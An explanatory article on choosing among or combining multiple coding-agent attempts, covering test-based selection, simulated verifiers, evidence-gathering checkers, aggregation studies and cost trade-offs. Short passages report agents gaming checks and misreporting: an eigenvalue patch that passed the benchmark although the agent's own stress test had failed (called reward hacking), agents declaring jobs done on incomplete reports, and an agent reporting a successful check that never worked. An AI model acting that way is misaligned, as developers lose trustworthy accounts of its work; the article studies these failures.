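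The ceiling rises if the tests get stricter or if the chooser adds a different kind of check. If tests pass a share s of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones, they multiply the odds (the ratio of correct attempts to wrong ones) by s/f. In the example, the tests pass every correct attempt and 20% of the wrong ones, so they multiply the odds by 5, from 1:19 to 5:19, or 21% correct. A second check that is equally strict and makes unrelated errors would multiply the odds by 5 again, to 25:19, or 57% correct, while rerunning the same tests would leave them unchanged.

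By this measure, the generated tests in Ahmed and colleagues' study multiplied the odds that an attempt was correct by only about 1.3 for the best system (0.73/0.56) and by at most about 1.7 for the other four. Newer models presumably write better tests. But for a developer to be 90% sure that a passing attempt is correct when p = 0.05, the tests must accept no more than 0.6% of wrong attempts.

The calculation also treats wrong attempts as independent, each with a one-in-five chance of passing, but attempts with the same fault usually pass or fail together. Every cached version of the orders page passes the existing tests, so f is 1 for that fault.

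### Predicting the test results

To run a project's tests, an agent needs a working copy with the right dependencies, which is hard to build for some projects. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from real test runs to predict the results instead. The model reads the patch and the tests, reasons about what would happen, and writes a test report followed by a verdict of 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. To choose among attempts, the team asks for three verdicts on each and takes the attempt with the highest average.

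Using the simulator to choose among eight attempts per issue raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier trained verifiers, which estimate the chance of success from the agent's trajectory, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Song and colleagues used the same simulator to choose among attempts in SWE-Master.

However, the simulator's prompt in SWE-World includes the benchmark's tests and the developer's own fix, along with an instruction to compare the attempt with that fix. Someone choosing among patches for an open bug has neither the tests nor the fix. Access to them may account for much of the lead that the verifier scoring 68.2% has over the other two.

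Even with the key, the simulator made many mistakes. The version that chose among the attempts judged 75.4% of them correctly. Its other published scores imply that it accepted about 27% of the wrong attempts and rejected 23% of the correct ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by roughly 3. The special training seems to have mattered less than the reasoning. GLM-4.7, a general model that Sun and colleagues only prompted for the task, was right 76.8% of the time. In a separate comparison on a smaller training set, having the simulator reason before its verdict raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

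Another experiment in SWE-World measures the value of real execution more directly. Sun and colleagues had an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 work on SWE-bench Verified, once with real output from every command and once with a model simulating the output of any command that ran project code. The agent solved 68.4% of the issues with real output and 60.2% with the best simulator, even though that simulator had seen the developer's fix. The experiment tested writing patches rather than choosing among them, but the result is a good reason to run the code wherever possible.

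### An agent that gathers the evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) began *Agent-as-a-Verifier* by examining how well reading-based scores separate good attempts from bad ones. They took five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. All five had succeeded on 50 tasks and all five had failed on three, so the choice mattered only on the other 36. They scored those 180 attempts with the method of Kwok and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the 36 tasks, the top two scores differed by less than 0.02.

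The solution the judge scored highest was correct on only 24 of the 36 tasks. This is stronger evidence that the judge was choosing at random than the narrow range of its scores, because scores that close can still be in the right order.

The alternative is to have an agent inspect what each attempt left behind. Sun and colleagues replayed the recorded commands to recreate the final state of each machine, then gave several copies of a model separate jobs:

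- One lists the claims on which the attempt depends.
- Another writes down what the task requires, without seeing the attempt. This prevents an agent from redefining success as "the provided tests pass".
- A critic looks for gaps in the requirements, such as a result that would meet all of them without solving the task, and for requirements that a correct result could fail.
- The rest propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether the outcome proves anything.

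An ordinary program then combines the findings into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted". It never marks a final result as verified if the only support is the agent's own record of its work. This rule is for cases like the database query that failed even though its agent had reported a successful check.

| Chooser | Correct on the 36 mixed tasks | Correct on all 89 |
|---|---|---|
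| Reading, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Reading, best published setup (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | about 28 | about 78 |
| Gathering evidence, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| At least one correct attempt (pass@5) | 36 | 86 |

With the same model, gathering evidence found the correct attempt on six more tasks than reading did. Its advantage over the best reading setup was about two tasks, and that figure is inflated because Sun and colleagues counted a success whenever a correct attempt tied for first place. A developer would still have to choose among the tied attempts. Checking each attempt also took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three minutes and the reading judge took seconds per comparison.

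The six failures show where running the code stops helping. On two tasks, the decisive check couldn't be done, for example because it needed an image-recognition model that the test environment couldn't run. On two others, the checker compared a wrong attempt with data that the same attempt had produced, so the two matched. On the last two, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read the task too literally. One task named three Python libraries, and the checker rejected a program that also imported `sys`, a module that comes with Python. When Sun and colleagues repeated some of the checks with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected several errors but again compared wrong attempts with their own data and read tasks too literally.

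The same checks can also help an agent repair an attempt before it finishes. With the checker attached, one agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without it, but took about ten times as long. Each setup ran each task only once. Mei and colleagues report a similar gain on the same benchmark, where their critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 65.9% to 73.8%. The critic reviews the code while the agent works and withdraws a complaint about the code's behaviour only when execution shows that the agent has fixed the problem.

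### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Sun and colleagues found one attempt that received full marks on the benchmark but was refuted by their checker. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector (a direction that the matrix stretches without turning) faster than the standard NumPy routine. For two-by-two matrices, the agent had used a shortcut formula that is mathematically correct but loses precision when the matrix's entries differ enormously in size. After trying 4,083 matrices, the checker found one with some entries around 10²³ and others below 1, for which the result failed the task's stated condition.

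The benchmark missed this because its correctness tests use only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generates a hundred more per size but doesn't check the answers.

Sun and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking, which usually means gaming a test instead of doing the task. The term seems a little harsh for a rounding error on a matrix that few people would enter, but the agent delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had failed on a two-by-two matrix.

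An attempt can pass every test without solving the problem. It might handle only the inputs that the tests use, or remove a feature that no test covers. The project's maintainers might also reject a patch that works.

Once someone has found a counterexample, a developer can run it as an ordinary test on every attempt. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* has its checker examine each attempt separately and lists sharing checks between attempts as future work. On the orders page, for example, a checker that reloads the page after a change to expose a problem with the cache could run the same steps on the summary table, and might find a place where the application changes an order without updating the table.

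## Should the orchestrator pick one attempt or combine several?

An orchestrator can write a new solution from several attempts instead of picking one, which researchers call aggregation. This can succeed even when every attempt is wrong, a case where picking always fails, if the correct parts are in different attempts. But the result is new code, so the original attempts' test results and timings no longer apply to it. Parts that work separately may also depend on incompatible designs.

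On the orders page, the outcome depends on which attempts the orchestrator combines:

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Index and cache | They work well together. The page loads in 0.05 s from the cached copy, and in about 0.5 s instead of 4 s when the copy has expired. The list can still be 60 seconds old. |
| Cache and summary table | Both store an answer in advance, so they largely duplicate each other. The page gets 0.15 s faster, and the team has two copies to keep correct. |
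| Index and summary table | The page now reads the summary table, so the index does little for it but still slows down saving an order. |

An orchestrator could also take a smaller part of an attempt. The cached list goes stale because nothing clears it when an order changes. To build the summary table, the other sub-agent found and edited the places where the application changes an order. The orchestrator could drop the summary table and clear the cache in those places instead. If the sub-agent missed one, the list would be wrong for at most a minute, because the cached copy still expires, whereas the summary table would have stayed wrong.

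This combination can have a fault that neither attempt had. Suppose one request reads the orders just before a packer marks an order as shipped, then caches its list just after the application clears the cache. The cache then holds the old list for up to 60 seconds. The test for the stale list would still pass, because this fault appears only when two requests overlap.

### Combining the attempts or solving the problem again

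A model that reads several wrong attempts and then writes a correct solution may have combined their good parts, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem itself. To find out whether the attempts help, Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave the same model the same problems with and without four earlier attempts. The model was a small one, Qwen3-4B, and the 60 problems came from two mathematics competitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

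| Correct attempts among the four | Model reads all four | Model solves the problem afresh | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four attempts were wrong, the model did better if it solved the problem without reading them. After reading them, 85% of its wrong answers in one competition and 89% in the other matched one of the four, compared with 37% and 51% when it hadn't read them.

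Task difficulty could explain much of the harm that Kim and colleagues saw from summaries of failed attempts, but it can't explain this gap, because both methods were tested on the same problems. However, including attempts at unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so a long prompt may cause some of the harm by itself.

The model could combine attempts when a task required it. In an artificial test, each answer was the sum of two numbers that appeared in different wrong attempts. The model got 77% of the answers right when given the attempts and none without them.

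Aggregation looks most useful when exactly one attempt is correct, since voting seldom selects a lone correct answer. But aggregation's advantage over a fresh solution in that row was not statistically reliable, and neither was the vote's lead over aggregation in the last row. The results also come from a small model doing mathematics, which is very different from a coding agent that can run tests.

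### An orchestrator that never solves the problem

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, built a system in which the orchestrator decides when to make new attempts and when to combine old ones. ODSA stands for Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation. The orchestrator never writes a solution. It keeps the whole run in one conversation and starts workers, which are fresh calls to the same model. It has three actions:

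- *Discover* has a worker solve the problem from scratch, following a directive that the orchestrator writes. Each directive should differ from the earlier ones.
- *Compare* gives a worker between two and ten of the existing programs. Despite the name, the worker doesn't return a verdict. It checks the programs and writes a new one from their best parts, or tries a different strategy if they are all wrong.
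- *Accept* proposes one program as the final answer and starts a verifier, a worker that assumes the program is wrong and tries to prove it. The verifier traces the problem's examples, looks for an input that breaks the program, and considers whether it is fast enough.

If the verifier finds no fault, the run ends. Otherwise, the verifier writes another program to compete with the existing ones, and the run continues. The verifier sees only the problem and the proposed program, so another worker's persuasive explanation can't influence it.

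The orchestrator can make up to 20 worker calls before it must accept a program. If the verifier disputes that program, the orchestrator gets another 20 calls. A verifier that rejected everything would make this process endless, so Meng and Zhang allow only five acceptances, and the fifth is final and goes unchecked. The orchestrator can therefore make about 100 worker calls on one problem, though it usually stops before its budget runs out.

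On the orders page, three discover actions could produce the index, the cache and the summary table, and a compare action could combine the index and the cache. The verifier might then propose a test that changes an order and reloads the page. But it would count the stale list as an error only if the problem statement required a current list, because it has no other information about the shop.

#### Results at a similar cost

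Meng and Zhang compared ODSA with simpler methods, giving each about the same budget in dollars. In picking, a judge read a summary of the reasoning behind each attempt and chose the best one. In aggregation, a worker read the same attempts and wrote a new answer, using the same prompt as ODSA's compare action. In repeated revision, the model criticised and rewrote a single solution over many rounds.

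They tested three models on LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions with short answers. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Method | LiveCodeBench: Gemma 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | HLE: Gemma 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
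| Repeated revision | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Judge's pick | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| Aggregation | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| ODSA | 95.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |

Gemma gained most from combining attempts. On LiveCodeBench, aggregation raised its score by almost nine points and ODSA raised it by 14, while the judge's pick was slightly worse than a single attempt. DeepSeek had almost no room to improve on that benchmark, because one attempt already solved nearly every problem.

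The samples are small, with 50 problems per benchmark and three runs of each. For Gemma on LiveCodeBench, ODSA leads aggregation by eight results out of 150. For DeepSeek on the same benchmark, a single attempt, the judge's pick, aggregation and ODSA are within one result of each other.

Gemma's results for picking are also doubtful. On HLE, Gemma often replied in prose when it should have named an attempt, and the software took the first number in the reply as its choice. The same problem may have lowered its LiveCodeBench score. Without Gemma, the average gain over one attempt is 5.7 points for picking, 5.5 for ODSA and 4.5 for aggregation. The study therefore gives good evidence that combining can help a weaker model, but little that combining beats picking.

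The workers couldn't run code, either. With tests available, both the judge and the aggregating worker would have had much better evidence.

#### Which parts of ODSA help

Meng and Zhang removed one part of ODSA at a time and tested each version on only the short-answer questions of HLE. Most of the resulting differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

Removing the compare action from ODSA lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.0 points, although that action had produced between 49% and 77% of the final answers. The orchestrator apparently reached many of the same answers without combining attempts. Removing the verifier lowered accuracy by three or four points for two models but raised it by 3.3 points for Gemma, and the runs cost a quarter to a half less.

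The results for directives were mixed. Without them, GPT-OSS did 7.3 points better, DeepSeek did 3.3 points worse and Gemma did the same.

### Asking a model to compose a new patch

Unlike a contest program, which is short and complete, a patch has to fit into a large project. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested aggregation on SWE-bench Verified with a coding model of the same name. The model was given the issue and several patches, and told to analyse the main differences and then write its own edits. Scores rose as more patches were included, without any special training for this task. The prompt also included the claim that only one attempt is right. That may be false, and it encourages the model to pick one attempt instead of combining several.

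In their worked example, the model combined 14 attempts to fix gabbi, a program that tests web services. A gabbi test file can name a data file, which gabbi should look for relative to the test file. Instead, gabbi looked in the folder the user had started it from and ignored any subfolder in the name. Only attempt 10 addressed both problems.

Kimi-Dev identified this and wrote a new patch that also addresses both. Attempt 10 would probably have failed if applied unchanged, because one of its edits replaces a passage that isn't in the file, judging by the other attempts. The new patch contains a correct version of that edit, as do several other attempts. In this small example, the correct parts were in different attempts. However, the issue comes from a collection that the team also used for training, so the model may have seen it before.

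The team called these observations preliminary. *Kimi-Dev* reports its best score, 60.4%, from picking one patch. The model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue, and the system kept the patch with the best test results. Even with only three patches and three tests, this method scored higher than a majority vote among 40 patches.

### Merging fragments by fixed rules

A program can also merge patches by fixed rules, without a model that might invent new code. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, built PatchFusion, a program that does this, and tested it on patches that six systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. The best system had fixed 396 of the 500 bugs, and 443 of the bugs had been fixed by at least one of the six.

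PatchFusion works in four steps:

1. It merges identical patches and records how many systems wrote each one.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names in the code.
3. It picks a representative patch from the group with the strongest support.
4. It splits the patches into small edits, each consisting of a stretch of the original code and its replacement. It then tries to rebuild the chosen patch from edits that at least two patches share, and keeps the result only if it meets limits on size and scope.

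One of PatchFusion's successes was fixing a bug that made Django, a web framework, start a database's command shell without the user's environment settings. The fix needed changes in two places. Each change appeared in three of the six patches, but none of them worked. PatchFusion combined the two changes and dropped the extra tests and comments, and the resulting patch passed the benchmark's tests.

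Such rescues were rare. The table gives the number of bugs fixed, including results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses other programming languages and had patches from seven systems:

| Method | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct patch available | 443 | 263 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 |
| PatchFusion without the merging step | 421 | 230 |
| Best single system | 396 | 218 |
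| DeepSeek V4 Pro picks a patch | 396 | 214 |
| Random choice (expected) | 388 | 212 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro writes a merged patch | 317 | 183 |

Merging fixed only five more bugs on Verified and six more on Multilingual. Most of PatchFusion's advantage came from picking a better patch before merging. But merging never turned a correct patch into a wrong one in these tests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse when it wrote a merged patch than when it picked one. On Verified, 96 of its merged patches couldn't be applied, often because of formatting errors. Of the 404 that could, 78% were correct, close to its 79% when picking. An agent that could see the error and try again would probably close much of the gap. But DeepSeek's merged patches fixed only bugs that at least one of the six systems had already fixed, 317 in all.

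PatchFusion needs attempts that overlap. If each sub-agent follows a different directive, as on the orders page, their patches may have no edits in common, leaving PatchFusion nothing to merge. It also treats repetition as a sign of correctness, so it can keep a mistake that several attempts share.

### When to pick and when to combine

Other studies also suggest that combining attempts rarely solves a task that every attempt failed. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), which tested mostly outside coding, the combined answer was correct when every attempt was wrong on only about 1% of all questions. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a system for visual puzzles solved seven more puzzles when a judge chose the answer than when a majority vote did. Letting the judge also write combined solutions added one more.

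The comparison between picking and combining depends on four quantities. Let P be pass@k. When at least one attempt is correct, picking succeeds with probability s and combining with probability a. When none is, picking always fails, while combining succeeds with probability b. Combining is better if:

> aP + b(1 − P) > sP

How well a model preserves correct work usually matters more than how often it repairs failed work. In the earlier example with four attempts, P was 0.87. If combining solves one in ten of the tasks without a correct attempt, it gains 0.1 × 0.13, or 1.3 percentage points. But if a is five points lower than s, because the model sometimes spoils a correct attempt, combining loses 0.05 × 0.87, or more than four points.

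Picking is safer when the tests can identify a working attempt, or when the attempts rest on different designs, like the cache and the summary table. Combining makes more sense when each attempt lacks something specific and the missing parts are in separate places, as in the Django bug. Combining also requires tests that cover how the parts work together. If all the attempts fail and nobody can tell which parts are good, Farmanfarmaian's results support making a new attempt without including the failed ones in its prompt.

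An orchestrator can find usable parts by searching the trajectories, as the model in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* does. It can start with the points on which the final solutions disagree.

A developer can limit the risk by treating the combined patch as one more attempt and keeping the originals. ODSA does this with the programs from its compare action, and the puzzle system does it with its combined solutions, most of which didn't change the final choice. For the orders page, the orchestrator could use a fourth worktree to add the index to the cached version, along with code that clears the cache whenever an order changes. It would then rerun all the tests, including one with overlapping requests, and compare the combined version with the index-only version. The page already loads in half a second with the index alone, so the shop may not need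 the cache.

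## When is the extra cost worth paying?

A developer who runs three sub-agents on the orders page pays for all three and keeps one patch. The same money could buy a longer run by one agent, more careful checking of its work, or an attempt by a stronger model. Several attempts are worth paying for only if they beat both a single ordinary run and these alternatives.

### What a run costs

Most of the bill is for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An agent calls the model at every step, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. Providers store text they have already processed in a cache and charge less for rereading it, but an agent rereads it so often that cached text can still be the largest part of the bill.

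Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, priced GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. Suppose an agent starts on the orders page with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, then adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 steps, 500 of which the model writes itself:

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the conversation from the cache | 2.84 million | $1.14 |
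| New input | 108,000 | $0.43 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.50 |
| Total | | $2.07 |

Three such attempts cost $6.21. One agent that works for 100 steps costs $6.11, because it rereads a longer conversation at each later step. Doubling the length of a run can therefore cost about as much as making two more attempts.

Comparing the attempts also costs money. If one attempt costs C and the comparison costs J, the total for N attempts is N × C + J. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-VERIFIER* for three attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using the judging method of Kwok and colleagues, with each model judging its own attempts. The total was 3.50 times the cost of one run for MiniMax-M2.7 and 4.19 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so judging cost as much as 0.5 and 1.19 additional runs. Judging raised MiniMax's score only from 75.5% to 75.9%, and DeepSeek's from 72.6% to 74.3%. Always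 choosing the best attempt would have raised them to 82.2% and 80.6%.

Waiting for every sub-agent to finish can also take longer than running a single attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 10 minutes two times out of three and 40 minutes otherwise, which is 20 minutes on average. All three sub-agents finish within 10 minutes only 30% of the time, so the average wait for the slowest is 31 minutes.

An orchestrator that doesn't wait for its workers may act too early. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared an orchestrator that paused for its workers with one that kept working. With minimal instructions, the one that kept working finished in less than half the time but scored about 6 points lower. Samway and colleagues read some of its trajectories and found that it often relied on incomplete reports or declared the job done while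 workers were still busy.

The studies here include the price of tokens but not the cost of the machines that run the attempts. Each attempt needs its own installed dependencies and test runs. If three agents run their tests on one laptop at the same time, they slow one another down and distort the load times being compared. The orchestrator should therefore time the finished attempts again, one at a time.

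### Several short attempts or one long run

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared ways to spend up to $2 on each of 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. These included calling a model repeatedly to write a complete program each time, running a single agent that could test and revise its program, and running three such agents with a third of the budget each. The repeated calls solved the most problems at every level of spending, for every model and difficulty level. Some failed agents had kept adjusting the same wrong approach.

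Contest problems suit repeated model calls unusually well. There is no codebase to explore, and the contest site's judge identifies a correct program, so a correct attempt isn't missed when choosing among the results. An agent looking for a bug in a large project has to read and test code.

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for comparing methods with different prices. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method has the highest value of:

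> −ln(1 − p) / c

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each one multiplies the probability that all of them fail by 1 − p. Taking the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition, so −ln(1 − p) divided by the cost of an attempt measures the progress each dollar buys toward at least one correct solution. If a cheap model succeeds 40% of the time for $2 and a stronger one 70% of the time for $5, the formula gives 0.26 for the cheap model and 0.24 for the stronger one, so the cheap model is slightly better. With $10, five cheap attempts include a correct one 92% of the time, and two strong attempts 91% of the time.

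The rule assumes that the chooser can recognise a correct attempt. If the chooser finds one in only 70% of the cases where one exists, the five cheap attempts succeed 65% of the time. A single attempt by the stronger model succeeds 70% of the time and costs half as much as the five together.

For agents, Dong and Shigida found that the most efficient spending limit per attempt was finite, so past some point it was better to start over than to continue. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar on much larger jobs, but there the existing code was worth keeping. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, they either continued its conversation or cleared it every three hours and let the agent carry on from the code. The fresh sessions improved faster during the first hour in all six comparisons, though only one ended clearly ahead. Clearing the conversation costs little, so it is worth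 trying before paying for more agents.

### One agent told to check its work

The main experiment by Lyu and colleagues tested whether sub-agents help an agent build a whole program. They drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench, where the agent can run the program it has to rebuild, and 30 from NL2Repo, where it gets only a written specification of a Python library. They compared a Codex agent working alone with one given an extra sentence that allowed it to delegate independent parts of the task. The second agent delegated in every run, typically starting seven to ten sub-agents.

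Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete. Lyu and colleagues saved the code every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each copy, so they could also compare the setups after equal time or equal spending. The table gives the average share of tests passed and the average cost per task, with all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices:

| Model and benchmark | One agent | With sub-agents | Cost ratio |
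|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7%, $3.02 | 70.6%, $11.56 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2%, $5.69 | 77.4%, $18.32 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5%, $1.77 | 71.0%, $5.52 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5%, $5.50 | 84.2%, $14.30 | 2.6 |

Sub-agents added 1.2 to 4.7 points. More than half of the largest gain came from a single task, and two runs of the same setup on one ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the agent with sub-agents. For example, after spending $3 on ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent passed 67.6% of the tests, while the agent with sub-agents passed none. Using the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the sub-agents cost more than using a single agent and gave worse results.

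Sub-agents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, and Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of those to find out why. One reason was that single agents stopped too soon. In all 17 runs the team read by hand, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. For a database tool, those checks never connected to a database.

The team then added one sentence to the single agent's prompt. It told the agent to try the original program's commands, options and input formats first, record the results, and check its own program against them before finishing. The table gives the change from a single agent without that sentence:

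| Model | One agent | With sub-agents | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points, 275% more cost | +6.7 points, 50% more cost |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points, 291% more cost | +0.8 points, 5% more cost |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points, 176% more cost | −1.5 points, 9% less cost |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence achieved three quarters of the average gain from sub-agents for less than a fifth of their extra cost. But much of its gain came from a few tasks. On the atlas task, for example, the single agent passed 47% of the tests without the sentence and 75% with it, compared with 77% with sub-agents. The median gain across tasks was 1.3 points with the sentence and 4.9 with sub-agents.

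GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops, which may be why neither addition helped it much. On these tasks, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol raised the single agent's score by 17 points, about twice the gain from giving GPT-5.6 Sol sub-agents. The replacement also raised the single agent's cost by 16% at the same token prices.

An agent told to check its work needs something reliable to check against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, where no original program was available, Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to check every example in the specification. It scored lower on all four than it did without the instruction.

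The orders page does have a reference, because the old version is slow but correct. The developer could add this to the prompt:

> Before you finish, change an order in every way the shop allows. After each change, check that the new page shows the same list as the old one.

An agent that followed this instruction would find the stale list, for the price of a few more steps.

### Cohere's teams of agents

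Cohere, an AI company, ran a similar study on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Samway and colleagues had a lead agent assign work to other agents, each of which saw only its own part. The Japanese technology site @IT reported that a single agent scored 52.1% with minimal instructions and a team scored 61.8%. More detailed instructions to plan, implement and then check the program raised the single agent to 57.7% and the team to 63.1%. The detailed instructions reduced the team's lead from 9.7 points to 5.4. The teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent.

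Much of that money did not improve the score. A team that used workers at every stage scored 63.2% and cost $510 for all 200 tasks, while a team whose workers only explored the original program and helped to plan scored 63.6% and cost $249.

Cheaper planners also helped. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planners and Sol as the lead, the team scored 60.5%, achieving almost half of the all-Sol planning team's gain over a single agent for 14% of that team's extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone.

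The two studies disagree about which tasks benefit most from extra agents. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. The studies used different agent programs and different settings for how long the model reasons, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

### What carries over to alternative attempts

In both studies, several agents split one job, so neither study tested best-of-N. Their results for single agents still apply. Anyone who claims that several attempts are worth the money should compare them with one agent with good instructions, and repeat the comparison when a new model comes out.

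The problems of joining separate pieces don't arise when sub-agents try alternative solutions to the same problem. Lyu and colleagues found these problems in runs with sub-agents, which broke working code more often and more severely, and some of which ended with a program that couldn't be built.

Variation between runs is useful when someone can choose the better run, though it was a nuisance in these studies. If two runs differ by 7 points on average, the better one is on average 3.5 points above their mean. On ProgramBench, two separate attempts and a perfect chooser would therefore gain about 3.5 points at twice the cost of one attempt. With the same model, dividing the work gained 1.2 points at 3.2 times the cost. Lyu and colleagues didn't test choosing between separate attempts. A real chooser would gain less than a perfect one, though on this benchmark it could run both programs against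 the original.

Cohere's result on planning suggests a cheaper way to explore alternatives. Three inexpensive sub-agents could each investigate one fix for the orders page and report what it would change and what might go wrong. A stronger orchestrator would then choose one fix and write the patch. This would save most of the cost of the two discarded patches, but the orchestrator would be choosing based on predictions instead of working code.

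### Three runs or a stronger model

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, measured the cost of repeated attempts proper. They ran Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, up to three times on every task in Terminal-Bench and compared the results with single runs of more expensive models. The last column divides the extra cost by the number of extra tasks solved, both relative to one ordinary Kimi run:

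| Setup | Solved | Total cost | Cost per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Kimi run | 59.2% | $30.55 | |
| Three Kimi runs | 64.0% | $91.65 | $14 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6 run | 62.9% | $44.53 | $4 |
| One GPT-5.3 Codex run | 64.7% | $64.63 | $7 |
| Two compacted Kimi runs | 65.9% | $38.67 | $1 |
| Three compacted Kimi runs | 69.7% | $58.01 | $3 |

Three ordinary runs gained 4.8 points at three times the cost of one. A single run of GPT-5.3 Codex did slightly better and cost about 30% less.

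Compaction, which shortens the conversation whenever it reaches a set length (here 16,000 tokens), reversed that result. Nguyen and colleagues' version deletes long command outputs and reduces each command to a short record, such as the name of the file it read. It keeps the task description and the latest steps in full, and the agent can read a file again if it needs the deleted contents. At the next compaction, the program discards the previous shortened history instead of shortening it further. One compacted run cost about $19 and solved 61.4% of the tasks, slightly more than an ordinary run.

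The gain of 10.5 points from three compacted runs may be partly luck. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a single run solved the same share of tasks, but three runs reached only 65.2%. Also, a small classifier chose among the attempts, rather than an orchestrator. It used features such as the number of steps and how many lines an attempt shared with the others. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on graded attempts by another model, and most developers have no such collection.

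Still, compaction saves just as much whoever chooses among the results. A developer who plans several attempts should first make each one cheaper, for example by keeping long test logs out of the conversation.

### Stopping early

If a reliable test exists, making the attempts one at a time saves money because the developer can stop at the first success. With a 40% chance of success per attempt and a limit of four, this takes 2.2 attempts on average and succeeds 87% of the time, the same as four parallel attempts. The drawback is a longer wait if the early attempts fail.

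Without such a test, an orchestrator has to judge when to stop. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), it decides after every attempt. The orchestrator starts a solver that sees only the original problem and returns an answer, its reasoning and a stated confidence. The orchestrator then either starts another solver or writes the final answer itself, with a limit of eight attempts. According to its prompt, one attempt isn't enough evidence, agreement should count when the solvers reached the same answer by different methods, and repeated failure can mean that the problem is too hard for them.

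On LiveCodeBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both orchestrator and solver unless noted, the results were:

| Method | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 77.1% | not given |
| Always eight attempts, then a model picks | 81.1% | $1.51 |
| ATLAS | 82.3% | $0.53 |
| ATLAS, choosing a model for each attempt | 85.6% | $0.69 |
| ATLAS, writing an instruction for each attempt | 89.1% | $0.52 |

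Deciding when to stop reduced the cost by almost two thirds without lowering the score. The last row is also some of the best evidence for directives, which had mixed results in Meng and Zhang's system. But here the orchestrator can write each directive after reading the earlier attempts, for instance to settle a point they disagree on. It can't do that if all the sub-agents start together. Qin and colleagues also tested this version on only two benchmarks.

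Relying on agreement between sub-agents is riskier in a real project than on a short contest problem. If the first two sub-agents both cache the orders page, an orchestrator might take their agreement as a reason to stop trying alternatives.

### Comparing only the doubtful steps

Zou and colleagues run the agent only once, and a small model scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and carries out the one the small model rates highest.

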